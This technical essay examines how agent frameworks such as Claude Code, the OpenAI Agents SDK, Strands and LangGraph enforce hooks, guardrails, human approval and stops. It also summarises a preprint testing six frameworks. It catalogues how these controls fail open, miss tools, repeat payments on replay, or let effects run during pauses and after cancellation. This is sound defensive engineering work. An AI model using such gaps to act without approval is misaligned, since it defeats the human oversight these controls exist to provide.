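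Keeping a running total in hooks is also awkward. If a budget hook adds 40 dollars to its ledger before a refund and another hook denies the refund, the ledger contains a payment that never happened. Counting in `PostToolUse` avoids this, but that event covers only successful calls. A refund that pays out and then times out triggers `PostToolUseFailure`, so the developer needs a second counting hook there and a third hook before the call to enforce the limit.

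In one case, Claude Code doesn't rank conflicting decisions. When a call needs permission, hooks for the `PermissionRequest` event run alongside the application's `canUseTool` callback, and the earliest decision applies. If a hook script approves the refund in a few milliseconds, the approval stands even if a supervisor would have refused it a minute later.

### What may already have happened

OpenAI's input guardrails run in parallel with the agent by default. If the guardrail takes $g$ seconds and the agent's work takes $m$, the customer waits about $\max(g, m)$ seconds instead of $g + m$. But the agent may already have run tools by the time the guardrail trips.

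Suppose the guardrail calls a second model and takes four seconds. The agent looks up the order after one second and pays the refund after three. At four seconds the guardrail trips, the SDK throws its error, and the run halts before the agent sends the e-mail, so the customer receives 40 dollars without an explanation. An effect handler always intercepts a request before its effect happens, whereas a parallel guardrail is a separate computation that can throw an exception into the run later.

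Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the guardrail finish before the model starts. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this when starting the main agent would cost or risk too much. For an agent that can pay refunds, the default of running both in parallel is a poor choice unless something else checks the payment. OpenAI also publishes a separate Guardrails library, which can wrap its ordinary model clients as well as its agents. In that library, the developer sets when a check runs by choosing its stage. OpenAI's *Quickstart* places "preflight" checks before the model call and "input" checks in parallel with it.

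Claude Code runs `PreToolUse` hooks in parallel and the tool call waits for them, so the delay is roughly that of the slowest hook. Strands runs its handlers in order, which adds up their delays. Strands suggests putting fast authorisation checks first because a refusal then avoids a slow check by a language model.

A developer can also mark a Claude Code hook as asynchronous. The hook then runs in the background, and Claude Code ignores any decision it returns because the action has already gone ahead. A script can produce the same result by accident if it starts a background process to make the decision and then exits. Claude Code stops reading shortly after the script ends, so a later "deny" has no effect. However, if the script prints "allow" and leaves a background process attached to its output, Claude Code treats the output as untrusted and blocks the call.

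### When the check itself fails

A check fails open if the action goes ahead when the check breaks, and fails closed if the action stops. Most Claude Code hooks fail open by default. A script blocks a call by exiting with code 2 or printing a denial. Any other non-zero exit code, including the conventional Unix failure code 1, lets the call continue to the permission rules unless the output contains a valid decision. The call also continues if the script prints malformed JSON or never starts because its path is mistyped.

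Timeouts follow the same pattern. The default limit for scripts and web endpoints is ten minutes on most events, so a stalled policy server could delay a refund for ten minutes, after which the refund would go through if the permission rules allow it. Anthropic advises against relying on a stalled hook to block a call. Since version 2.1.295, developers can set `onFailure` to "block" on script and web hooks so that a crash, timeout or invalid output stops the call.

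What happens by default when a hook fails depends on the setup. A timeout blocks the call if the check is an Agent SDK callback. On Windows, a failing script hook can also block the call if Git Bash, a Unix-style shell, is missing. Installing Git for Windows can then make the same hook fail open. A team that needs a specific behavior should set `onFailure` explicitly and test it by deleting the script.

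In Strands, each handler makes this choice through its `on_error` property, which can be "throw", "proceed" or "deny". The default, "throw", fails the whole invocation, so a crash in the limit check prevents the refund but also leaves the customer without a reply. With "deny", the model receives the refusal and can still write to the customer. I would use "deny" for the refund limit and keep "throw" for errors a developer needs to notice at once.

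OpenAI's separate Guardrails library fails open by default. If a guardrail can't run, for example because the configuration names a model that doesn't exist, the library reports that the tripwire was not triggered. The strict setting, `raise_guardrail_errors`, makes it raise an exception instead. OpenAI calls the default "fail-safe mode", which is confusing because in Saltzer and Schroeder's principles "fail-safe defaults" means refusing access unless something grants it. For sensitive actions in authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises failing closed if the review times out or is unavailable.

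A guardrail can fail while appearing to work. In OpenAI's sample code, a guardrail uses another agent to check whether a message is maths homework, and trips if the reply's `isMathHomework` field is true. If the other agent returns no final output, the condition evaluates to false and the guardrail doesn't trip. Another version of the sample reverses the condition, so the guardrail trips when the message is *not* homework, although the surrounding code is written as if it will stop a request to solve an equation. Both versions return a boolean, so a type checker accepts them.

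Redaction after a call can also fail open. Claude Code requires replacement output for its built-in tools to have the same structure as the original. If a hook removes a card number from a shell command's output but returns plain text instead of the expected object, Claude Code ignores the replacement and the model receives the card number. Claude Code does not check this for MCP tools, so the model would receive whatever the hook returned, whether that was the redacted refund receipt or an invented one.

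### The tools a vendor says it covers

OpenAI's tool guardrails apply to function tools, which developers create with the SDK's `tool()` function. They don't apply to hosted tools, which run on OpenAI's side, or to the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches. A later edition of OpenAI's guide adds handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another, to these exclusions. The SDK presents handoffs to the model much like function tools but runs them by a different route. According to the same edition, `agent.asTool()`, which turns an agent into a tool for another agent, doesn't directly offer tool guardrails either.

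Whether the other guardrails run depends on an agent's position in the chain. Input guardrails run only for the first agent, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. If a reception agent hands a conversation to a refund specialist, which issues the refund and hands the conversation back, neither an input nor an output guardrail on the specialist would run. OpenAI therefore tells developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

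Claude Code's stated coverage is much wider. `PreToolUse` hooks apply to all built-in and MCP tools except one that ends the conversation. Hooks from settings files and plugins also run inside sub-agents, and the hook input identifies which sub-agent made the call. This avoids the gap in the Goose report, where a sub-agent's tool calls never produced an approval request. However, the hooks cover only tool calls, and content can reach the model in other ways. When a user mentions a file with `@`, Claude Code normally inserts the contents while building the prompt, so a hook on the file-reading tool doesn't run.

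Configuration can further reduce the calls a hook covers without producing an error message. A hook for every tool on the `payments` server needs the pattern `mcp__payments__.*`. The shorter `mcp__payments` matches no tool, so the hook that enforces the refund limit would never run. Claude Code can also filter shell commands by pattern before it starts a hook, but Anthropic describes that filter as best-effort and recommends permission rules for a hard allow or deny.

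Strands calls `before_tool_call` before each tool execution, but only for agents whose configuration includes the handler. A developer who adds a second agent with the refund tool has to register the limit on that agent too.

### What a verdict leaves out, and why that can help

A verdict hook has less control over the rest of the run than an effect handler does. It can let the run continue with the tool's answer or a refusal, or it can end the run. Like tool middleware, it can't repeat the rest of the run or continue its own code after the rest of the run finishes.

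Some hooks come closer by making the model run again. A Claude Code `Stop` hook runs when the agent has finished responding and can tell it to continue, for example because the customer hasn't been sent an e-mail. Claude Code ends the turn after eight continuations in a row, but the count resets whenever the model calls a tool, and developers can raise the cap. In Strands, a `Guide` answer after a model call discards the response and requests a new one. Strands Agents warns that the framework doesn't limit these retries. One example in its guide returns "Use a more professional tone" after every model call, whatever the model wrote, so as written it would never let a reply through. In both frameworks, the hook influences the rest of the run by adding text that the model may or may not follow.

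The method signatures in Strands Agents list the answers that each event accepts, so a type checker can flag an answer that an event doesn't support, such as a `Deny` after the tool has already run. But no type requires the handler to be there. If someone deletes `interventions=[RefundLimit()]` from the agent's configuration, the program still runs and will pay 400 dollars.

An effect row can catch that deletion, but not with the refund handler from the first example, because that handler performs `refund` again and leaves the row unchanged. The developer needs two operations, `request_refund` and `pay`, and the agent may perform only the first. The handler checks the amount and then performs `pay`. The outermost code accepts only `pay`, so without the handler, `request_refund` remains in the row and the program doesn't compile.

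As an administrative substitute, Claude Code lets an organisation put hooks in managed settings, so that users can't disable them from their own settings or a project's. This guarantees that a hook stays in the configuration, but not that its pattern matches the refund tool or that its script works.

But limiting hooks to a fixed set of answers makes them easier to combine and audit. Two Claude Code hooks with four possible decisions each give 16 combinations, and a single ranking of the decisions resolves them all. An auditor can read the request and the verdict without working out what a wrapper might have done with a function it received. Strands makes a similar case for its typed answers over its older hooks, which change event objects directly. If an older hook sets `event.cancel`, the framework can't distinguish a hard refusal from a suggestion to try again, and when two plugins edit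 the same field, the later edit silently replaces the earlier one.

A request and a verdict can both be plain data, so the check can also run in a separate process, in another language or on a company-wide server. OpenAI recommends a similar design for cybersecurity work, in which a separate policy component or reviewer receives the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it. An effect handler's resumption is much harder to send to another machine because it contains the program's local variables and its place in the code.

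Claude Code's script hooks run in separate processes but still have the user's full permissions. A faulty refund check could therefore delete files, and the deletion wouldn't trigger any other hook.

Strands' answers also differ in how they can be transmitted and recorded. A `Transform` contains a function that edits the event in place, so it can't be sent to another process as plain data, and an auditor can't tell from a log entry that reads "transform" whether the refund went up or down. Guidance that a handler adds before or after a model call bypasses Strands' session management, so the saved session can include the model's changed reply but not the instruction that caused it.

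## Pausing for human approval and resuming by replay

A wrapper can wait for a supervisor only while its process keeps running. An interrupt saves the run and lets the process exit, so a supervisor can answer Friday's question on Monday. LangGraph, the library underneath LangChain's agents, provides this through its `interrupt` function.

A LangGraph program is a graph of nodes. A node is an ordinary function that reads a shared state and returns changes to it. This one requests approval before it pays the 40-dollar refund:

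```python
def refund_node(state):
    approved = interrupt("Refund 40 dollars on order A17?")
    if approved:
        receipt = pay_refund(state["order_id"], 40)
        return {"result": receipt}
    return {"result": "refused by the supervisor"}
```

The caller, which is the code that runs the graph, looks like this:

```python
config = {"configurable": {"thread_id": "order-A17"}}
paused = graph.invoke({"order_id": "A17"}, config)
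question = paused["__interrupt__"]

# after the weekend, perhaps in a new process
outcome = graph.invoke(Command(resume=True), config)
```

According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, the two calls to `invoke` work as follows:

1. The first `invoke` runs the graph until `refund_node` reaches `interrupt`. That call raises an exception, which leaves the node and travels up the call stack to LangGraph's runtime.
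2. The runtime saves the graph's state under the thread identifier `order-A17`. It does this through a checkpointer, the component that writes state to storage.
3. `invoke` returns, and the caller finds the question under `__interrupt__`.
4. The caller invokes the graph again with the same thread identifier and a `Command` that contains the answer.
5. The runtime loads the saved state and runs `refund_node` again from its first line. This time `interrupt` returns `True` instead of raising an exception, and the node pays the refund.

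`interrupt` pauses the run by raising an exception, so a broad `except Exception` around it catches that exception and the run doesn't pause. If the code after that block pays the refund, it does so without approval.

The second `invoke` is the closest thing to a resumption in the common agent frameworks. Like the function an effect-handler clause receives, it takes an answer and returns the result of the rest of the run. If the run pauses again, the result is another question. The caller can choose the answer, delay it or never send one. The caller can also run code after the rest of the run has finished, which tool middleware can't do. But the caller receives only what a node passes to `interrupt`, whereas an effect handler receives every operation of the kinds it handles.

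### Repeating the past

LangGraph saves the graph's state and the answers so far, but not the program's stack, which holds the local variables of every running function and its current place in the code. An effect handler's resumption includes the part of the stack between the handler and the operation. LangGraph has to rebuild that part by running the node again. In an early guide, LangChain contrasted this rerun with Python's `input()`, which waits for the user to type and then continues from the same point.

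Koppel, Scherer and Solar-Lezama (2017), in *Capturing the Future by Replaying the Past*, worked out when such a reconstruction is correct. They wanted resumptions in languages that have only exceptions and mutable variables. Their first example multiplies `choose [2,3,4]` by `choose [5,6]` and collects every product. An effect handler would resume each `choose` several times. Their version instead runs the whole expression six times, each time with a list of the values that the `choose` calls should return. The first run gets 2 and 5, the second gets 2 and 6, and so on. Each run records its choices, and that record determines the list for the next run.

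Their general construction represents a resumption as a block of code paired with a list of recorded answers. To resume with the answer $y$, the program appends $y$ to the list and runs the block from the start. In LangGraph, the block is the node and the list contains the answers to its interrupts. Both systems also use an exception to leave the block.

To show correctness for a block with one interrupt, let $E[\,\cdot\,]$ be the node's code with a gap where the interrupt stands, $q$ the question, and $k$ the reconstructed resumption.

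$$k(y) \;=\; \big(\textit{answer} := y;\ E[\,\mathsf{interrupt}(q)\,]\big) \;=\; E\big[\,\textit{answer} := y;\ \mathsf{interrupt}(q)\,\big] \;=\; E[\,y\,]$$

The first step is the definition of replay, which stores the answer and then runs the node from the start. The middle step moves the assignment past all the code before the interrupt, which is valid only if that code is pure, meaning it computes the same values each time and has no side effects. The last step holds because `interrupt` returns a stored answer if there is one. For a small language with a two-way choice, Koppel and colleagues also prove that a replay guided by the recorded choices reaches the same point as the original run.

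The condition still allows an effect if the program records its result and reads the record on the next run. Koppel and colleagues do this for every effect in the block. LangGraph's `interrupt` records only the answers to interrupts, so the middle step fails for any other effect that comes before the pause in the same node.

### A refund paid twice

Suppose a developer puts the payment first and the pause second, because the supervisor only has to choose the wording of the e-mail:

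```python
def refund_node(state):
    receipt = pay_refund(state["order_id"], 40)
    wording = interrupt("How should we tell the customer?")
    return {"result": receipt, "wording": wording}
```

The node runs once up to the pause and again after the answer, and it makes the payment both times. If a second interrupt follows the first, perhaps to ask whether to close the ticket, the node runs three times.

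| Run of the node | One interrupt | Total paid | Two interrupts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays, then pauses | 40 | Pays, then pauses at the first question | 40 |
| 2 | Pays, gets the answer, finishes | 80 | Pays, gets the first answer, pauses at the second question | 80 |
| 3 | | | Pays, gets both answers, finishes | 120 |

In general, a node with $n$ interrupts runs $n + 1$ times, and code that follows $i$ of them runs $n + 1 - i$ times, so only code after the last interrupt runs once. The mistake is also hard to find afterwards. The earlier runs of the node never returned, so the graph's state contains only one receipt, for 40 dollars.

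Loops make the repetition worse. Suppose a node sends the supervisor a reminder, pauses to ask for an amount, and repeats both steps until the answer is valid. If the supervisor gives two invalid answers and then a valid one, the four runs of the node send one, two, three and three reminders, for a total of nine. The total grows with the square of the number of questions. LangChain's early guide used such loops to validate answers, but its current guide warns against them. The recommended design has one interrupt per node and a graph edge that leads back to the node after an invalid answer. As LangChain now points out, the code above the interrupt still runs again on each resume, so this design would send six reminders in the same example.

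Nondeterministic code causes a different failure. If the node calls a language model to propose the amount and then pauses for approval, the replay calls the model again. The supervisor may approve 40 dollars, and the node may then pay 60 because the model proposed that amount on the second run. LangChain's examples avoid this by putting the model call and the tool call in separate nodes.

Replay can also match an answer to the wrong question. LangGraph matches answers to interrupts by position, so the first recorded answer goes to the first `interrupt` that the replay reaches. Suppose a node requires approval for refunds above a limit that it reads from a database, and later asks whether to close the customer's account. On Friday the limit is 30 dollars, so the run pauses over a 40-dollar refund. By Monday someone has raised the limit to 50. When the supervisor approves the refund, the replay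 skips the first interrupt and uses the "yes" to answer whether to close the account.

Most of the harm in practice is probably milder than this. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, Anthony describes duplicate log lines on every resume and asks how a node can detect that it is running again. According to the reply, LangGraph has no supported way to do this. An internal flag exists, but LangGraph also sets it when it retries a failed node, so it doesn't reliably show that a person has answered. The reply suggests splitting the node, or writing a marker into the state and skipping the work on the second pass. The paused node can't save the marker itself, because a node changes the state through its return value and it hasn't returned yet. An earlier node or an outside database would have to store it.

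### Keeping the payment out of the repeated code

The simplest remedy is to make the payment after the last interrupt in the node, as in the first example. Resuming after a pause then doesn't repeat the payment, but a retry after another failure still can, for example if the node crashes after paying but before returning.

The next option is to put the payment and the pause in separate nodes. LangGraph saves the first node's result before the second starts, so the resume begins at the second. However, a node can call a subgraph as a function, and if something in that subgraph pauses, LangGraph also restarts the calling node from its first line. A payment made in the calling node before the subgraph call therefore happens again, even though the payment and the pause are in separate nodes.

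An idempotency key lets the payment provider recognise a repeated request. It prevents duplicate payments wherever the payment call appears in the node, as long as the key is the same on every run. If a developer generates a random key inside the node, each replay produces a new one and the provider makes a second payment. A key built from the order number and the purpose of the refund stays the same across replays.

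The remaining remedy is to record the payment itself, so that the replay reads the receipt instead of paying. This meets the condition in Koppel and colleagues' argument directly. In LangGraph, a developer marks a function as a task:

```python
@task
def pay(order_id, amount):
    return pay_refund(order_id, amount)

def refund_node(state):
    receipt = pay(state["order_id"], 40).result()
    wording = interrupt("How should we tell the customer?")
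    return {"result": receipt, "wording": wording}
```

On the first run, LangGraph executes `pay` and saves the receipt. On the second, it returns the saved receipt instead of executing `pay` again, so the customer gets 40 dollars whether the payment comes before or after the pause.

Tasks bring LangGraph closer to an effect handler, because the runtime can answer a call to a task either by running the function or by reading its recorded result. They also let a developer write the whole refund script as one function, with ordinary `if` statements and loops instead of a graph. LangChain's *Functional API* describes this style, in which replay starts at the beginning of the workflow and repeats every effect that happened outside a task before the pause. Task results must be plain data, such as text, numbers and lists, because LangGraph has to store them.

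### Recorded steps in durable-execution engines

Durable execution means saving a program's progress at key points so that it can continue after a pause or a crash. LangChain's *Durable execution* tells developers to put each side effect and each non-deterministic operation in its own task or node.

Recording steps does not protect against a crash that happens just after the payment provider moves the money but before LangGraph saves the receipt. On resuming, LangGraph runs the task again. A system that repeats unfinished steps executes each one at least once. The alternative is to record the attempt first and never repeat it, which executes each step at most once but can leave a customer without a refund. AWS's *Best practices* for its durable-execution toolkit also has developers choose between the two. For refunds, it is sensible to repeat the step and send an idempotency key with it.

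The size of the gap depends on when LangGraph writes its checkpoints. In "sync" mode, it writes each one before the next step starts. In "async" mode, it writes while the next step runs, so a crash can lose a checkpoint. In "exit" mode, it writes only when the run finishes, fails or pauses. That is enough to resume after a later approval, but if the process crashes before the pause, LangGraph has no record of the steps it had completed.

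Some teams run LangGraph on a durable execution engine such as Temporal. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* requires the developer to declare whether each node and task runs as an Activity or in the Workflow, and raises an error if the declaration is missing. An Activity may use the network, and Temporal retries it if it fails. Workflow code must be deterministic, which rules out network calls, file access, random numbers and reading the clock. The declaration works roughly like an effect row, since it separates code that may act on the world from code that may not. But a type checker rejects a wrong effect row before the program runs, while a wrong Temporal declaration leads to an error on replay.

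When a node calls `interrupt` under Temporal, another program reads the pending question through a query and sends the answer as a signal. Temporal keeps the record, so LangGraph's checkpointer can stay in memory. But an interrupt has to be inside an Activity, and Temporal retries a failed Activity from its first line. A payment above the interrupt in the same Activity would presumably also run again after the answer, so the advice about separate nodes still applies.

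Recorded steps also don't prevent a second run. If a customer double-clicks a refund button, two runs start, each with its own record, and each issues the refund. In the documentation of a small task library, Kludex treats resuming and duplication as separate problems, using recorded steps to make a single run resumable and a key on the request that starts a run to merge duplicates into one.

### LangChain's approval middleware

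Developers who only want approval for certain tools don't need to call `interrupt` themselves. LangChain has middleware that does it for them:

```python
HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(
    interrupt_on={
        "refund": {"allowed_decisions": ["approve", "edit", "reject"]},
        "lookup_order": False,
    },
    interrupt_mode="per_call",
)
```

The supervisor can approve the 40 dollars, edit the amount to 30, or reject the refund with a reason that the model reads. After an edit, the middleware by default puts a note before the tool's result telling the model that a reviewer replaced the call. A fourth decision, "respond", skips the tool and returns the supervisor's own text as its result. LangChain intends this for tools that ask a person a question, and warns against using it to deny an action, because the model receives the text as a successful result. If the supervisor "responds" to the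 refund with "I'll look into it", the model is told that the refund call succeeded when no refund was made.

The middleware has two modes:

| | Batched | Per-call |
|---|---|---|
| When it pauses | After the model's reply, before any tool starts | As each tool call that needs review starts |
| Interrupts | One per model turn | One per tool call that needs review |
| Answers | A list in the same order as the requests | One decision per interrupt identifier |
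| Status | Default | Requires version 1.4.6; recommended for new agents |

LangChain plans to make per-call mode the default in its next major release. One advantage of this mode is that each answer identifies the interrupt it responds to. In batched mode, a client that returns two decisions in the wrong order approves the refund that the supervisor rejected.

Replay also reruns the middleware's `when` function, which a developer can add so that only some refunds need approval. If the function now returns false, the tool runs and the middleware ignores the supervisor's answer, even a rejection. Suppose the function requires approval for any refund that exceeds the day's remaining budget. On Friday evening 20 dollars remain, so the 40-dollar refund pauses. On Monday the supervisor rejects it, but the budget is back at 100 dollars, so the function returns false and the agent pays the refund.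 A `when` function should therefore depend only on the arguments of the call, which don't change during the pause.

In per-call mode, a client can also cause a double payment while correcting a mistake. Suppose two refunds are waiting, and the client sends an approval for the first together with an edit that omits the amount for the second. LangGraph rejects the edit, but it may already have paid the first refund while still listing it as pending. If the client then corrects the edit and resends both answers, LangGraph pays the first refund twice. LangChain advises clients to either check the answers before sending them together or send them one at a time.

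The order of the middleware list matters in per-call mode, because wrappers listed before the approval run again on resuming. The budget wrapper from the earlier example adds the amount to its ledger before it calls `handler`. If it is listed before the approval, it counts a 40-dollar refund as 80 dollars. It refuses a 60-dollar refund even after the supervisor approves it, because counting the refund twice would exceed the 100-dollar budget. This doesn't happen in batched mode, because the approval comes before any tool wrapper starts.

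LangChain also recommends listing the approval before the retry wrapper, so that a retry doesn't ask the supervisor again. Since the budget belongs inside the retry, as shown earlier, the full order is `[approval, retry, budget]`. One approval then covers every attempt, so after repeated timeouts the agent can pay more than the 40 dollars the supervisor approved.

### Waiting for days

Interrupts handle long waits better than most effect-handler languages do. A LangGraph run can wait indefinitely, and any process with the same code and access to the saved state can continue it. This requires a checkpointer that writes to a database. With the in-memory version that LangChain suggests for testing, a restart loses the paused run, as it would in Eff.

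Language-level resumptions can survive a restart in some cases. Koppel and colleagues mention delimcc, an OCaml library that copies parts of the stack and can save a resumption to disk. It depends on low-level details of OCaml's runtime, and the approach would not work in many implementations of Java, for example. Replay needs only exceptions and storage. Its record is also small, because it grows only when the program performs a recorded effect, while a saved stack reflects every step of the computation. Web developers used replay before there were agents. In the WASH framework, a single function displays a form and acts on the visitor's reply. The framework runs the function once to display the form and again, with the reply in a log, to act on it. Koppel and colleagues show that such a log is equivalent to a saved resumption.

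LangGraph can also check the answer's type, as a language with typed operations does. A developer can attach a schema to an interrupt, such as one with a true-or-false field and an optional note. If the answer doesn't fit the schema, LangGraph reports an error and the caller can send a corrected answer.

LangGraph saves the state and the answers but not the node's code, so deploying a new version during a long wait changes what happens after the pause. If the new version adds an interrupt above the old one, the answer meant for the old interrupt goes to the new one. A resumption held in memory would still refer to the old code.

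The facts behind an approval may also change while the run is paused. For example, a colleague may have refunded order A17 by hand on Saturday. LangChain advises rereading prices, stock and policies before acting on an old approval, and a refund node should also recheck the order. This check should come after the interrupt, because a check placed before it would run again on replay and could send the node down a different path.

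A `Command` contains an answer but no proof of who gave it. When a company handles approvals in a separate system, LangChain recommends treating the resume value only as a sign that the operator has returned. One node submits the refund to the approval system and saves the job number, and a second node pauses. After the resume, the graph reads the decision from the approval system and pauses again if there isn't one yet. If the supervisor wants to refund 30 dollars instead of 40, the change requires a new job, because the approval system has a record only of the 40-dollar refund.

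## What a pause, a cancellation or a timeout stops

`interrupt` pauses the node that calls it, which pauses the whole run only if nothing else is running. But a model can request several tool calls in one reply, and a graph can have parallel branches. Suppose the model requests the 40-dollar refund and the e-mail announcing it together, and only the refund needs approval. The e-mail is then a sibling call, meaning one that the framework schedules in the same step as another. It may go out before the supervisor decides, so the customer could be told about a refund that she then rejects.

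Sajjad Khan tested cases like this in *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint from July 2026 that treats stopping an agent as a matter of software correctness. Khan is its only author. He also wrote the external gate that the preprint recommends and distributes it as a Python package, although he declares no competing interest. His standard for a stop has four clauses:

1. An effect that needs approval does not happen before someone decides.
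2. A rejected effect never happens, even if the program requests it again.
3. An effect that has happened once does not happen again when the run resumes by replay.
4. After a cancellation or a timeout, no further effect of that run happens.

### Six frameworks, tested without a model

Khan's probes are small programs with a fixed plan, so a model's choices can't affect the outcome. The tools write to a log instead of moving money, and each probe checks whether an entry appears when it shouldn't. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, parallel calls come from the model's reply, so Khan scripted the reply. Each result was the same in at least three separate environments.

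The frameworks were LangGraph (version 1.2.7), its JavaScript edition LangGraph.js (1.4.7), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI (1.15.1).

| Framework | Sibling runs during approval pause | Finished effect repeats on resume | Effect lands after cancellation | Effect lands after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes on a worker thread, no if asynchronous | Yes |
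| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread, no if asynchronous | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread, no if asynchronous | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before execution | Not tested | Yes on a worker thread | Lands first, then the timeout is reported |

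All five frameworks that require approval before a tool runs let a sibling tool call run during the pause. CrewAI's human review came after the tool had run, so there was no pause before execution to test. *Airlock* (2026) tabulates the stop controls of later versions. It lists a hook before tool calls in CrewAI 1.15.28, but human review in that version still follows execution.

The replay column shows that the double payment described earlier results from a design choice. LangGraph restarts the node in both languages, while the other three frameworks with a result in that column reuse finished work. Their "no" applies only to finished work. According to LlamaIndex's *durable workflows*, completed steps don't run again after a restore, but a step that was partway through when the program saved its state restarts from the beginning, so a refund paid early in that step would go out twice.

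### Why the sibling runs

LangGraph executes a graph in supersteps. In each superstep, it runs all the ready nodes concurrently and waits for them to finish before starting the next. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows of three to eight nodes. Each had one approval gate and one to three nodes with effects, and the other nodes only read. Khan sorted the effects by position relative to the gate.

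| Position of the effect | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the gate, same superstep | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the gate, later superstep | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the gate | 0 of 363 |

The supervisor's speed doesn't affect whether the sibling's effect happens, because the superstep finishes before `invoke` returns the question to the caller. Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the effect occurred in all 20 repetitions at every length. In a separate demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

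In the LangChain forum thread *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, the user gui asks how a failed guardrail could stop an agent that runs beside it. A reply that cites LangGraph's source explains that when one node raises an ordinary exception, the asynchronous runner cancels the sibling nodes still in progress. `interrupt` also raises an exception, but the runner explicitly excludes it from this rule, so the siblings keep running. Cancelling siblings on an interrupt would help only with slow ones, since an e-mail that takes 100 milliseconds to send has usually gone out by the time another node calls `interrupt`.

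In another forum thread, *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, MSJavaScript wants one part of a workflow to wait for long computing jobs while the rest continues. The reply describes a separate test, on LangGraph 1.2.9, in which one branch waited on an interrupt and an unrelated branch had two nodes, `c1` and `c2`. `c1` ran during the pause because it was already scheduled, but `c2` ran only after the resume. An interrupt therefore stops too little in the current superstep and, for a program like this one, too much in the next, because the unrelated branch would wait through a six-hour job.

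Khan describes the sibling result from the point of view of an operator who requires approval before a refund and expects the refund to wait. In his sweep, effects behind the gate did wait in all 363 cases. The effects that ran were on parallel branches with no gate of their own. For the refund and the e-mail, the simplest remedy is to send the e-mail in a later step that needs the receipt, which is how `settle` was written. The developer could also require approval for both.

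Khan did not test LangChain's approval middleware. Its batched mode pauses before any tool starts, so it should hold the e-mail. In per-call mode, the e-mail would presumably be sent.

### How often models ask for both at once

To test whether real models produce the triggering plan, Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless lookups, and ran each task 100 times per model. He counted the replies that requested the consequential call together with a lookup. He then ran the three tasks most likely to trigger the problem through LangGraph with live models.

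| Model | Requested both together, ten tasks | Effect ran during the pause, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not run |
| DeepSeek (V4-flash, then deepseek-chat) | 0% | 0 of 300 |

The rates differed widely between tasks. GPT-4o produced the plan in 75% of runs of a clean-up task and never in a money transfer, while Claude produced it in 34% of transfers and never in the clean-up. The results also depended on the route to the model. Through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, Llama almost never combined calls. To check this, Khan removed the consequential tool. GPT-4o still requested both lookups together in 12 of 15 trials, but Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek did so in none of 90, so he retested those three through other providers. Llama's rate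 rose to 8%.

The right-hand column adds up to 215 of 1,200 runs. Whenever a model produced the plan, the effect ran during the pause, as expected from the scheduler's design. The total should be read with caution, though, because the test graph put the approval on one branch and the consequential effect on the other. If a developer had attached the approval to the consequential call itself, the calls running during the pause would have been the harmless lookups. A plan with two consequential calls in one reply, such as a refund and an e-mail, is more worrying when only one of them has an approval attached.

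Khan also recorded 431 tool-calling turns on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in shops and airlines that he did not write. Models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 replies that contained a consequential call also contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o combined two or more changes in nine of 52 such replies, and Claude never did. On five tasks that Khan designed around two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs.

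The frequency therefore depends mostly on the task, and GPT-4o is an old model by 2026. In τ-bench, the reference solutions need at least two changes in 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks. The benchmark's agent keeps only the first tool call of each reply, which avoids sibling calls but takes more turns.

### Work that outlives a cancellation or a deadline

Whether cancelling a run stops a tool depends on how the developer wrote the tool. In Python's asyncio, a function can give up control at each `await`, and the event loop can cancel it there. A blocking function never gives up control, so frameworks run it on a worker thread, which asyncio can't stop. If a customer-service employee cancels the run while a blocking `pay_refund` is running, the program reports the cancellation, but the 40-dollar refund still goes out a second later. In JavaScript, even asynchronous code keeps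 running, because nothing can interrupt a promise from outside.

The table in *Airlock* is consistent with this for other versions. The OpenAI Agents SDK 0.24.0 cancels asynchronous tools at their next `await` but does not stop synchronous ones. AutoGen 0.7.5, an agent framework from Microsoft, cancels asynchronous tools and kills code executors but lets synchronous tools finish.

Timeouts vary more. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in limit for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program, but the effect still happened after the deadline. CrewAI waits for the tool to finish, even past the deadline, and then reports a timeout. By then the effect has happened, but nothing is still running. The OpenAI SDK rejects its timeout setting on a synchronous tool, so the developer learns of the problem when writing the agent.

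A cancelled LangGraph run can also issue the same refund twice. In *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, CxyZyr asks about stopping at any moment, and a reply explains that LangGraph saves state only at step boundaries and reruns an unfinished node on resume. If someone cancels during the refund and resumes after the worker thread has paid it, the saved state contains no receipt, so the node runs again and pays another 40 dollars. An idempotency key would prevent the second payment.

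Open approval requests cause a different race. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a design guide for the software around a model, warns that if a request stays on screen after a stop, a late "Allow" can still run the step. It recommends that a stop withdraw every open request and halt the agent's helpers. It also recommends telling the model whether nobody refused the call, the call did not run, or it did not finish. If a stop closes an approval request and the framework reports "denied, do not retry", the model may tell the customer that a supervisor refused the refund. The guide lists truthful reporting to the model as an open item, and the rules on new tools, approval requests and helpers as tested. Its test plan stops the agent in each phase and repeats the race-prone phases thirty times.

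### What users and maintainers have reported

Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 direct reports from other people, five about parallel interrupts, six about replay and two about cancellation. None describes a sibling's effect happening while someone was deciding. He suggests that people may not notice or may blame the tool. That is possible, but the sibling problem still has no documented case in the field, whereas users have reported the replay and cancellation problems.

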